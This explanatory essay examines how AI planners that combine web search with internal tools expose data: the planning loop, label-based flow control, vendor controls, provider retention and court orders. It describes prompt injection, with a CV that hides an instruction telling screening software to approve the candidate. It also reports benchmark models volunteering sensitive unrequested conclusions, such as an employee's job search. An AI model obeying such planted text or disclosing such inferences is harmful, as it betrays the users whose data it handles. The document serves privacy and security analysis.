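# Data exposure in AI planners that combine web search with internal tools

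## How an assistant plans with web search and internal tools

In many AI assistants, a language model reads a user's request, chooses which programs to run, reads their output and then chooses again. This model is the planner, and the programs it can call, such as a search engine, a database query or a mail reader, are its tools. Two risks arise when the same planner can search the open web and read an organisation's internal systems. First, the planner, which often runs on another company's servers, receives more data than any single tool may receive. Second, a web page, which anyone may have written, can mislead the planner into misusing its internal access.

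Assistants commonly combine web search with internal tools. Microsoft's Copilot assistant includes an agent named Researcher, which writes long reports from the web and from the files, emails, meetings and chats that the user already has permission to open. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot are built similarly. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as products in which a powerful remote model reasons over a project's files while a program on the user's side carries out the plan.

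### The planning loop

A planner only produces text. The application, an ordinary program around the planner, reads that text and runs the tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's function-calling guide give developers nearly the same sequence to follow.

The application first sends the planner the user's request and a list of tool descriptions. Each description gives the tool's name, explains in plain language what the tool does and when to use it, and lists the inputs it accepts. For example, the weather tool in Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* requires a location and accepts an optional temperature unit. The planner does not receive the tool's code, only the description and, later, whatever the tool returns.

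The planner then replies with an answer or with a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and fills in its inputs. For example, it might call the weather tool with "Paris" as the location. A single reply can hold several calls. The application runs each tool, adds the result to the text that came before, and sends all of it to the planner as a new request. This repeats until a reply contains no calls, and the application shows that reply to the user.

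The planner's context is all the text it receives at one step. It includes the developer's standing instructions, the request, the tool descriptions, and every earlier call and result. For models that write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, OpenAI requires the application to send that reasoning back as well. Tool descriptions take up room in the context even if the planner never uses the tools, which is one reason OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn.

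Anthropic runs its web search and page-fetching tools on its own servers, so one request from a customer's application can trigger several searches, and the results enter the context before the application sees them. Research agents often split each round of the loop into smaller tasks. The agent in *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026), built for experiments on company documents, makes one model call to write queries for both the private documents and the web, another to pick five documents from the returned titles and snippets, and others to read them and attempt an answer. The maximum number of rounds is twice the number of links in the question's chain.

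Many applications connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format that saves developers from writing a new connection for every pairing of assistant and system. A small program called a server lists the tools it offers, accepts calls to them and returns the results. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024. By July 2026, the project was reporting close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

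The project's announcement of the July version includes a sample call to a search tool. Apart from the protocol's routing details, the call contains the tool's name, the query "otters", and the name and version of the application making the call, but not the user's request.

### Why the context goes back at every step

A language model keeps no memory of a task between calls. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the model as predicting the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Information missing from that text can affect the prediction only if the model learned it in training. If the fifth call in a task has to compare a price on a web page with a price in a contract, the text of that call must include both prices or something worked out from them.

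OpenAI describes each request to its interface as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic tells developers that they always send the full conversational history.

A server can store the conversation history between calls, but this does not give the model a memory. With OpenAI's stored conversations, the application sends only the new material and an identifier. OpenAI's servers add the rest, including earlier tool calls and their outputs, and the model reads everything again. OpenAI bills all the earlier input in the chain as input at each new step. Govaerdhanan (2026), a volunteer moderator on a help forum, explains that for OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the server rebuilds the full conversation and puts every prior turn into the model's input. This explanation is not from a specification, but the billing rule is consistent with it.

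The one hard limit is the context window, the maximum number of tokens a single request can use, including the model's output. A task of four or five calls usually fits. When a longer task exceeds the window, the application has to drop older material or replace it with a summary, so the planner may be working from a condensed history.

### A purchasing question, step by step

Suppose a purchasing manager at a garden pump manufacturer asks an AI assistant whether the company's contract with Brennick, a fictional supplier of pump housings, is still competitive. The contract sets a price of 4.20 euros a unit for 300,000 units a year, or 1.26 million euros a year.

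The assistant has four tools. The contract store and the finance ledger are internal tools, meaning they read or change the organisation's non-public data, and both run on the manufacturer's premises. The web search engine belongs to a search company. The page reader, a small program that also runs on the manufacturer's premises, fetches the page at a given web address and returns its text. The planner runs on the servers of an outside model company.

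A component's host is the organisation whose computers run it, so the host receives whatever the component receives. (The Model Context Protocol documentation uses "host" to mean the application itself.) In the trace below, the application runs on the manufacturer's servers and passes every message along, so it has its own row only at the end.

| Step | Component | What it receives | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
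| 1 | Planner, first call | Standing instructions, the manager's question, descriptions of the four tools | Model company |
| 2 | Contract store | The search terms "Brennick" and "pump housing" | Manufacturer |
| 3 | Planner, second call | Everything in step 1, its own first tool call, and the contract: 4.20 euros a unit, 300,000 units a year, renewal terms | Model company |
| 4 | Finance ledger | The supplier's name and a period, the last twelve months | Manufacturer |
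| 5 | Planner, third call | Everything in step 3, its second tool call, and the ledger's total of 1.26 million euros paid | Model company |
| 6 | Web search engine | The query "cast aluminium pump housing unit price large orders" | Search company |
| 7 | Planner, fourth call | Everything in step 5, its query, and a list of page titles, addresses and short extracts | Model company |
| 8 | Page reader | The address of one page from the list | Manufacturer |
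| 9 | Website | A request for the page at that address | Whoever runs the site's servers |
| 10 | Planner, fifth call | Everything in step 7, the address it chose, and the page's text, which quotes 3.70 to 3.95 euros a unit for orders above 250,000 | Model company |
| 11 | Application | The finished answer, for the manager's screen | Manufacturer |

The assistant reports that the contract price is roughly 6 to 14 per cent above the quoted range, or 75,000 to 150,000 euros a year at the contract's volume, and suggests raising this before renewal.

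The planner chose this order of steps. It could have searched the web first, or called the contract store and the ledger in a single reply. It also chose the wording of the query in step 6, when its context already held the contract and the ledger total. Microsoft explains that Copilot similarly composes a short Bing query from a few words of the user's prompt or of an uploaded file, and that the user can look up the exact query afterwards. Copilot uses the full prompt as the query only if the prompt is already very short.

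The contract itself entered the context at step 3 and stayed there, so it was part of the input to four of the planner's five calls, including the two after the web search.

At step 10 the context also includes a page whose author may be unknown to both the manufacturer and the model company. Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. In an example from David C, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate for interview. Prompt injection is possible because the instructions, the request and the retrieved material all reach the model as one run of text, and current models enforce no security boundary within it.

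### Where the planner runs

The model company is the host in five of the eleven rows in the trace. A different hosting arrangement would change those five rows, but the rest of the loop could stay the same.

An organisation can run the planner on its own machines, or a user can run one on a laptop, using a model that anyone may download. The manufacturer would then host everything in the table except the search engine and the website. Yu and colleagues mention Ollama and PrivateGPT as software for this. They also give the usual objection that local hardware limits the size of the model, and that the models that fit plan less well over long tasks than the best cloud models.

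An organisation can also run the planner in a cloud account that it rents, under its own sign-in rules and billing, but another company may still operate the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, Claude models in Foundry run in the customer's own Azure environment, and customers can choose where the processing takes place, but Anthropic operates the inference (the running of the model) and is the data processor (the party that handles the data on the customer's behalf). "Our cloud account" is therefore an incomplete entry in the last column of a table like the one above.

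Most office workers encounter planners in software that their employer buys, and the software vendor may host the planner. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that the OpenAI models in Copilot run in Azure. Microsoft may already store a customer's files and mail, in which case the planner's context goes to a company that holds much of the same material.

The vendor may instead pass the context to an outside model company. When Copilot uses Claude, according to the same June 2026 account, the data leaves Azure for Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mostly in the United States. Anthropic acts as a subprocessor, an outside company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf and under its oversight. Microsoft planned to turn the Claude models on by default for most commercial customers from January 2026, but to leave them off by default in the European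 Union, the EFTA states and the United Kingdom. Microsoft did not offer them in its government clouds. Two firms using the same product on default settings can therefore have different hosts for the planner.

The host can also change partway through a task. According to Microsoft, Researcher can write a report with one model and then have another review it to improve its completeness and structure. If one model is Claude and the other is an OpenAI model, work on a single report passes through planners with two different hosts.

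## Why the planner sees more than each tool is allowed to receive

A component's view is everything it receives during a task. In the purchasing example, the planner's view included everything the tools had returned, while each tool's view covered only its own call.

The argument that this happens in most assistants of this kind, and not only in one invented example, has four premises:

- The planner chooses each step from the results of earlier steps.
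- Those results therefore enter its context.
- A tool receives only the inputs of its own call.
- The software checks permissions call by call, usually against the user's identity and not against the planner's host.

If all four hold, the planner has a combination of data that no tool receives and no permission check examines.

### How far the premises hold

A planner can choose its steps before it receives any results. In *SPA* (2026), a design for assistants that keep data from one request to the next, a plan must satisfy a data-flow policy before it runs. A plan written before any results arrive cannot depend on them. For the pump housings, the manager's question contained enough information to plan the contract search, the ledger query and a rough web search. But it left out the order volume that made bulk prices relevant, and no planner can choose a page from search results it has not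 received.

Results also do not have to enter the context in full. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* compares two ways of attaching a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a customer record in Salesforce. With direct tool calls, the transcript enters the context when the first tool returns it, and the planner then writes it out again in full as input to the second tool. This can add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. The planner can instead write a short program that fetches the transcript and attaches it, so the text passes between the two systems without reaching the planner. In another example, a program filters a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and prints five of them for the planner. The application can also replace email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders, and put the real values back when the next tool needs them.

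A planner that receives references, such as file names or placeholders, instead of contents is therefore an exception to the argument, but only for work that a program can do without interpreting the material. A program could compare 4.20 euros with a quoted range, but first someone has to find the price in the contract and judge whether the web page describes a comparable housing. If the planner does not do this, a person or another model must. Whatever the program prints also returns to the planner's context. Even a single line saying that the contract price is above the range would reveal to the model company that the manufacturer may be overpaying.

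The Model Context Protocol deliberately limits what tools receive. Under its *Architecture* (2026), a server should receive only the context it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The application keeps the full history and combines what the servers return, so it has access to at least as much as the planner, but in the example it runs on the manufacturer's own machines and the planner does not. The protocol cannot guarantee that a tool's inputs are short, because the planner writes them. In the transcript example, direct calls sent the whole transcript to the customer-records tool.

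The planner sees more than each tool because it combines data from several sources, not because it receives more data. A finance ledger may hold millions of payments to hundreds of suppliers, and the planner received only one total. But the ledger does not contain the contract, the contract store does not contain the payments, and neither contains the prices on the web page.

Permission checks usually cover only what the user may access. Microsoft runs every Copilot prompt in the security context of the person who entered it, so an item can appear in the response only if that person may open it. In the example, the contract store and the ledger would each confirm that the purchasing manager has access. Neither would check whether the model company may receive the result, and the ledger would not account for the contract already being in the context. Yu and colleagues also note that access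 controls and sandboxes limit what an agent can do and reach, but a cloud planner still receives raw content from inside the permitted area. There are exceptions here too, since some vendors have added rules on what an assistant may process.

If the manufacturer ran the planner on its own machines, the planner would still combine the same information, but the manufacturer would already be entitled to every part of it. The argument matters most when another company hosts the planner.

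### Labels and permitted recipients

In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, set out a general method for deciding where combined data may go. Every item of data in the model has a security class. The notation A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B, and a combining operator, ⊕, gives the class of anything computed from several inputs. If A₁ to Aₙ are the classes of the inputs, the result may flow into an object of class B only if

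A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B

Denning showed that, under a few natural assumptions, the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound. This bound is the least restrictive class that still respects the restrictions of both, and the operator assigns it to any combination of the two.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a version in which the classes are lists of people. Each item carries a label, a mark stating who may receive it, and the label carries over to anything computed from the item. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a text made from both. In general, writing R(x) for the set of permitted recipients of x:

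R(x₁ combined with x₂) = R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂)

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) applies the rule that a tool call may send data out only if all recipients are allowed to read that data.

In the purchasing example, someone at the manufacturer first has to assign the labels. Suppose anyone may receive the manager's question and the public web material. The contract may go to the manufacturer, the model company and an outside law firm. The ledger total may go to the manufacturer, the model company and an outside auditor.

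| Item entering the planner's context | Who may receive the item | Who may receive anything based on the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, question and tool descriptions | Anyone | Anyone |
| Contract | Manufacturer, model company, law firm | Manufacturer, model company, law firm |
| Ledger total | Manufacturer, model company, auditor | Manufacturer, model company |
| Search results | Anyone | Manufacturer, model company |
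| Web page | Anyone | Manufacturer, model company |

The law firm and the auditor each lose access because neither may receive both documents. The search company loses access earlier, as soon as the contract enters the context. On a strict reading, the application must then refuse the query about cast aluminium pump housings, although the query contains neither the supplier's name nor the contract price. It must also refuse to fetch the web page, because the planner chose the address with the contract in its context. Even a query about tomorrow's weather would break the rule. Adding public material later does not restore access, because the set of permitted recipients can only shrink as the context grows.

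The rule would allow the web search if the planner ran it before opening the contract, because the planner would be working from the question alone. But the planner could not then use the contract's volume to look for large-order prices, and it could not search again after reading the contract.

The rule is this strict because information can reach a recipient even when nobody copies it. Denning's example is a line of a program that sets b to 0 if a is 0. If b was not 0 beforehand, anyone who checks b afterwards can tell whether a was 0, even on a run that left b unchanged. Denning called this an implicit flow. A planner could cause one by searching for alternative suppliers only when a contract is about to expire. The query might contain no private words, but a search company that knew of this habit could infer something about the renewal date. *SPA* carries labels along these dependencies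 as well as along copied data.

Denning also described an earlier design, Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor, in which a running process took on the combined class of every object it had read and never returned to a lower one. The strict reading treats a planner the same way. The objection is that most of what a planner writes does not depend on most of what it has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how labels pass through language models as an open problem, and concludes that for now one can only assume the output carries every label attached to the input.

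*GIF* (2026) proposes a finer measurement, which estimates how much information passes from each part of the input to the output. In one of its examples, an address in the input had no effect on the output. GIF assigned it zero flow, whereas a method based on attention weights (how heavily the model weights different parts of its input) still assigned it 9 per cent. A measurement like this might show that the weather query contains no information from the internal data. The pump housing query is harder, because the words "large orders" probably do depend on the contract's volume. The guarantee is also local, covering only small changes around one particular input.

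Until such measurements are reliable, an organisation that wants its planner to search the web after reading internal data has to allow exceptions to the strict rule. A person might approve each query, or the organisation might decide that certain kinds of query are harmless.

### Three separate permissions

Denning pointed out that the flow model separates the right to access information from the right to pass it on. For an assistant with web search and internal tools, the right to pass information on divides further into what the planner's host may receive and what each tool may receive. The purchasing manager may open the Brennick contract, but a confidentiality clause with Brennick could determine whether the model company may receive it. The manufacturer might accept that disclosure and still refuse to send the price to the search company.

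Microsoft 365 Copilot has a separate control for each permission. The user's own access rights limit which items Copilot can draw on. An administrator can set a rule that stops Copilot from processing files and emails with a chosen sensitivity label, such as Confidential, even when the user is allowed to open them. These items may still appear in the answer's citations, but Copilot does not use their contents. Another rule, in preview, blocks web search when a prompt contains sensitive data such as a passport number, while Copilot continues to use internal sources.

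The web search rule applies only to text that the user types into the prompt, and Microsoft states that the rule does not scan uploaded files. Based on that description, a price that Copilot found in a contract would not trigger it either.

#### Salesforce turns off masking

Salesforce, which sells customer-records software, switched off data masking for agents. Data masking controls what outside model companies receive by replacing personal details in a prompt with placeholders before the prompt goes to the model, then restoring them in the reply. In Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking*, the name Jim becomes "Person_0".

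According to Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking*, the company disabled masking in 2024 for Agentforce, its platform for AI agents. Masking added delay and hindered the planner, and many customers reported less accurate answers. In Salesforce's example, an agent that has to look up one customer's record and list similar accounts needs the details of the first record to recognise similar ones. Masking stayed on for other AI features, such as suggested replies to customers.

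Masking can make simpler requests fail too. Salesforce's training material describes a user who asks for help with the Amazon app. The software masks "Amazon" as a company name, so the model cannot tell which app the user means. In another example, the software mistakes a ten-digit order number for a US phone number and masks it.

Anthropic's placeholders work in its example because the planner only has to move contact details from a spreadsheet to another system. Masking fails when the next step depends on the hidden value, as in the search for similar accounts. This supports the premise that results have to enter the planner's context. However, Salesforce gives no figures for the lost accuracy, so we can't tell from its account how often the conflict arises.

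Instead of masking data, Salesforce relies partly on agreements that model companies will not retain it. These agreements restrict what a host does with the data it sees but do not reduce how much it sees. Salesforce also planned to offer Anthropic's Claude models inside its own network boundary, which would change where the planner runs but not what data its context contains.

#### GitHub's excluded files

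GitHub Copilot's content exclusion feature lets an administrator list files that Copilot must ignore. Programmers can still open those files, so the feature restricts what the assistant may receive. For some time, it did not cover the modes in which Copilot works most independently. GitHub's documentation warned that Edit and Agent modes of Copilot Chat, in Visual Studio Code and other editors, did not support exclusions. GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* gave a similar warning for Agent mode and Copilot's command-line tool.

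On 2 September 2026, GitHub announced in *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* that the Copilot app and command-line tool now apply content exclusions for Business and Enterprise customers. GitHub announced no change for Edit and Agent modes in editors, and it did not mention the Copilot agent that runs in its cloud. An organisation can therefore set one exclusion list and get different protection depending on where its programmers open Copilot.

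Information from excluded files can also leak where GitHub does support exclusions. Copilot may use details of an excluded file that the editor supplies indirectly, such as the types and definitions of names used in the code. In the lattice model, the file's label would carry over to those details, but a list of excluded file names does not cover them. According to the documentation, exclusions also do not apply to symbolic links (files that point to other files) or to repositories on remote file systems.

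#### The Copilot email fault

In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot let Copilot Chat summarise emails marked Confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though their organisations had set the rule against processing labelled items. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported it on 21 January. Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

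Office 365 for IT Pros also tested the rule after the fix, using a Confidential email about a made-up Project Bunny. The rule now worked as it should have throughout, with Copilot answering that it could find an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content.

In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson said that nobody had gained access to "information they weren't already authorized to see". The spokesperson added that access controls had remained intact, but that Copilot was designed to exclude protected content and had not behaved as intended.

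Microsoft's claim about access is plausible, because Copilot returned the contents of these emails to the users who had written them. But the organisations had set the rule to keep the mail out of Copilot, and it failed for those two folders. Microsoft's reassurance about what users may read doesn't address that failure, though the spokesperson's remark about the intended design effectively concedes that the planner should not have received the mail.

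The harm depends partly on which company hosted the model. If Copilot used an OpenAI model, the emails would have stayed with Microsoft, which already stored them, but if it used Claude, they would also have gone to Anthropic. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) raises the possibility that Copilot also processed other people's messages, since sent emails often include the thread below them.

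In The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at Amazon Web Services, argued that most executives think applying a label fulfills their duty of care, but that the protection also depends on the provider's most recent software update. Employees had little reason to notice that Copilot was ingesting confidential email, because a summary of their own email does not look like a security failure.

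### Sensitive conclusions from harmless results

Labels stop data from reaching a recipient who lacks permission for one of its parts, but they don't help when the recipient may have every part and the parts together reveal something more sensitive. This follows from Denning's definition of the lattice, which lets several items flow separately to a recipient if and only if their combination may flow there. For example, labels can keep a list of names matched with salaries from someone who may see only the names or only the salaries, but anyone with permission for both lists can match them.

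In the purchasing example, the model company is allowed to receive the contract and the ledger total, and the web prices are public. The label calculation therefore also allows it to learn that the manufacturer pays more than the quoted range and may want to renegotiate, although neither internal tool returned that conclusion. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research on AI agents, describes disclosure through combination as the outcome most specific to agents and least addressed by controls on single steps.

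*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models state such conclusions without being asked. In its example, an employee asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The bank statement contains a restaurant charge, and the calendar has a matching lunch. The contact list identifies the lunch guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history includes a query about whether non-compete clauses are valid. The assistant infers that the employee may be looking for another job and includes this in the report, which goes to the employee's manager.

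The TOP-Bench benchmark contains 1,000 invented tasks, in which nobody attacks the system or tampers with a tool. Each task has a sensitive conclusion that the task does not require. No single tool result supports this conclusion, but some combination of at least two results does. The model first receives the request and descriptions of six tools, and selects the ones it wants. It then receives stored results from those tools and writes its answer. Two to five of the tools are essential, and each essential result contains something the task needs and one fragment of the sensitive conclusion.

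In TOP-Bench, a single model combines pieces of information itself while doing an ordinary task, whereas in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), an adversary combines individually harmless answers from several agents to infer private information.

Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, completed the task in 98.0 per cent of cases on average, and their answers disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6 per cent. The disclosure rate varied little between models, from 86.4 to 90.6 per cent, but rose with the number of essential tools, from 78.7 per cent with two to 93.4 per cent with five.

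Qiao and colleagues then checked whether the design of the test had caused the high leakage rates. They tried two changes with two of the models: removing the irrelevant tools, and having the model call tools one at a time and read each result before choosing the next. Leakage was 85.5 per cent with either change, compared with 85.9 per cent in the matching standard runs. The six models still leaked in 82.3 per cent of cases on the one-third of tasks whose wording overlapped least with the sensitive conclusion.

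Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that these rates do not measure how often assistants leak in everyday use. They built every task so that a model has to read all the fragments to finish it. Some of the conclusions that count as leaks are also much less alarming than a secret job search. In one task, the model fails if it discloses that a person has "packet addressing signals in a network communication trace". Language models judged the answers, and human reviewers who checked a random 30 per cent of the benchmark agreed with the judgements on completion and leakage in 90.3 per cent of cases.

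However, the tasks do not force a model to disclose anything. In a background check, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B selected the same tools and received identical results. GPT-5.4 reported that the two records matched, which was all the task required. Qwen3-32B added that a code in the records indicated custody and a court outcome.

Instructions reduced the leakage only modestly. The four models that could run with or without written reasoning leaked in 89.4 per cent of cases with it off, and none of three added privacy instructions brought the rate below 86 per cent. With reasoning on, the rate was 81.4 per cent. An instruction to include only what the task needs lowered it to 69.8 per cent, but task completion fell from 97.9 to 94.2 per cent. Qiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on examples of safe and unsafe answers, which cut leakage on a separate set of 500 tasks from 78.4 to 64.8 per cent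 with little loss of completion.

All these measures change the model's answer, but the planner's host also receives the context. The six models selected exactly the essential tools in 88 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on how many tools the task needed. In those cases the context contained every fragment of the sensitive conclusion, even if the answer disclosed nothing.

The reasoning text can also expose the sensitive conclusion. In 440 of the 4,000 runs with reasoning on (11 per cent), the conclusion appeared in that text but not in the answer. A user who read only the answer would not notice the exposure, but a cloud-hosted planner would already have written the conclusion out in full on the host's computers.

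## What happens to data that reaches a cloud-hosted planner

Data is exposed to a host once the host can read it, whether or not anyone there looks. In the purchasing example, the Brennick contract was exposed to the model company from the planner's second call onwards. Privacy researchers often assume an honest-but-curious host, which runs the service correctly but may learn whatever it can from the data it receives. The exposure matters even if the model company has no interest in the price of pump housings, because an employee, a court or a later owner may obtain whatever the company has kept.

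### One request inside the host

The planner's third call contained both the contract and the ledger total. Encryption protects such a request on the way to the host, but the host has to decrypt it because a model on ordinary hardware cannot process encrypted text. For customers who choose processing in the United States or Europe, OpenAI uses a service from another company, Cloudflare, to decrypt requests in the region they chose.

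The model turns the text into key/value tensors, large arrays of numbers that it uses to generate its output. The fourth call will begin with the same text as the third, so the host can cache the arrays for that text instead of computing them again. OpenAI may store them, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model. Anthropic holds its version in memory and deletes it promptly after the cache expires, according to *API and data retention*.

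Providers keep saved conversations longer. OpenAI's Responses interface keeps response data for at least 30 days by default, so the five calls in the purchasing task could leave five stored responses. Its Conversations interface keeps everything until the customer deletes it. Anthropic does the same with session transcripts from Managed Agents, its service for running agents that keep state between calls.

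Anthropic's statements about ordinary calls are less clear. It states that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for certain models, but it also calls 30-day retention the standard setting, and customers who want no retention have to ask for a special agreement. A customer without one should probably plan for 30-day retention.

OpenAI also keeps abuse monitoring logs to help enforce its usage policies. These may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its safety systems flag a session.

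By default, no Anthropic employee can read retained conversations with the company's most capable models, according to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. A planner that handles pump contracts will probably trigger few flags, but one that reads reports of software flaws for a security firm may trigger more, because Anthropic's extra safeguards on these models concentrate on cyberattacks and biology.

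Which company keeps the data depends partly on how the customer buys the model. Amazon is the data processor if the customer calls Claude through Amazon Bedrock, while Anthropic is the processor if the customer uses Microsoft Foundry. Using outside tools also sends data to the companies that run them. For example, when OpenAI's servers call a tool on another company's server through the Model Context Protocol, that company's retention policy applies to whatever the planner sends it.

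OpenAI keeps objects that customers create with its older Assistants interface until the customer deletes them, and removes them from its servers 30 days after that. Anthropic stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on users' own machines so that organisations can retrieve them through an interface for compliance checks. It keeps these transcripts for six years unless the organisation sets another period or has a zero-retention agreement that covers them.

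### Zero data retention and its gaps

Under a zero data retention agreement, the host does not store a request's content after processing it. OpenAI leaves customer content out of its abuse logs and ignores any instruction to store a response. Anthropic does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer. Both companies must approve the customer first, and both still keep some data. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep content to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

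These agreements cover a single planner call better than they cover a whole agent.

| Agent feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Single planner call | Covered | Covered, except on Fable and Mythos models |
| Conversations and agent sessions that the host stores | Not covered | Not covered |
| Background and batch work | Background responses stay on disk for about 10 minutes; batches not covered | Batches not covered; 29 days |
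| Web search | Live search falls outside OpenAI's agreement for US health data | Search covered, but not the optional "dynamic filtering" of results |
| Connections to outside tools | The tool company's own policy applies | Not covered |
| Code in the host's containers | Temporary files remain until the container expires | Not covered; up to 30 days |

Anthropic also warns that zero retention may not apply to data that other companies' websites process during a search.

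Developers can unknowingly use features that their zero-retention agreement doesn't cover, because Anthropic does not block those features. If a programmer connects an outside tool, for example, the call succeeds and ordinary retention applies to that data. For customers under its US health-data arrangement, Anthropic returns an error for most requests that use uncovered features.

Keeping data out of a planner's context may increase how much of it the host stores. If a planner writes a program to process a long meeting transcript outside its context, and the program runs in Anthropic's containers, Anthropic may retain the container's data for up to 30 days, even for a zero-retention customer.

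Anthropic has a separate rule for its strongest models, which it designates as Covered Models. Since June 2026, it has required 30 days of data retention for them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* currently lists three versions each of Fable and Mythos, from 5 to 5.2. Anthropic's reason for the rule is that some attacks only show up across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works, and a system that discards each request after checking it could miss the pattern.

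Two months later, OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns across requests while the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a signal indicating the kind of activity found. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's rule. However, OpenAI's terms allow it to make particular models ineligible for zero retention for specific customers, after written notice.

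Anthropic has since announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with a gradual release from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Both companies' systems change where the stored copy is and who can open it, but the model still has to process the text on the host's machines.

### Court orders and a bankruptcy sale

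A court can order a host to keep data past its scheduled deletion. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* reports a May 2025 preservation order against OpenAI in the copyright case started by The New York Times. OpenAI had to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves.

*How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (OpenAI, 2025) lists who the order affected. It applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and to API customers without a zero-retention agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. Zero-retention customers were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored data to preserve. A company that had built its assistant on the API without a zero-retention agreement could therefore have its planner's data held because of the newspaper's dispute with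 OpenAI over its articles.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve data ended on 26 September 2025. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), it still keeps the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving logs from accounts associated with about 90 web domains that the newspapers named, including that of the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team can access the data from the earlier period.

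The newspapers also wanted to read users' conversations. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), they first requested 120 million ChatGPT logs, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed handing over only conversations that a keyword search linked to the plaintiffs' works. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce the whole sample. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but considered them sufficiently protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the existing limits on access. He also reasoned that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI.

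*OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that in March a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million anonymous conversations, which had only recently come to light. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that Anthropic was willing to produce five million user conversations in its own litigation.

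OpenAI says it removed or masked personal and other private information before giving access to these ChatGPT logs. Most of the logs probably look nothing like a planner's context, which would be harder to anonymise. Software can find a name or phone number fairly easily, but a price of 4.20 euros a unit is sensitive only to someone who knows whose contract it comes from, and the surrounding text may reveal that.

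Deleting data can also get a host into legal trouble. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had deleted or compressed billions of ChatGPT conversations so that nobody could search them. If courts punish such deletion, companies facing lawsuits will have a reason to keep more data than their usual terms suggest.

Data that a provider holds can also pass to a new owner. Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. On 2 December it announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a company called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million. According to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, user data will move with the platform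 so that existing users can keep access to their accounts. Character.AI says the deal excludes the accounts and data of users under 18 and is not a sale of data to a data buyer.

A coalition of US states objected to Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. According to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), the states count more than 21 million US accounts in their filing and note that some chats mention self-harm or suicidal thoughts. They argue that the purchase contract does not require the buyer to honour existing privacy policies or deletion requests after the sale closes. Character.AI had argued earlier that its privacy policy already permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The sale still needs a judge's approval, and CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*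 gives the hearing date as Monday 7 December.

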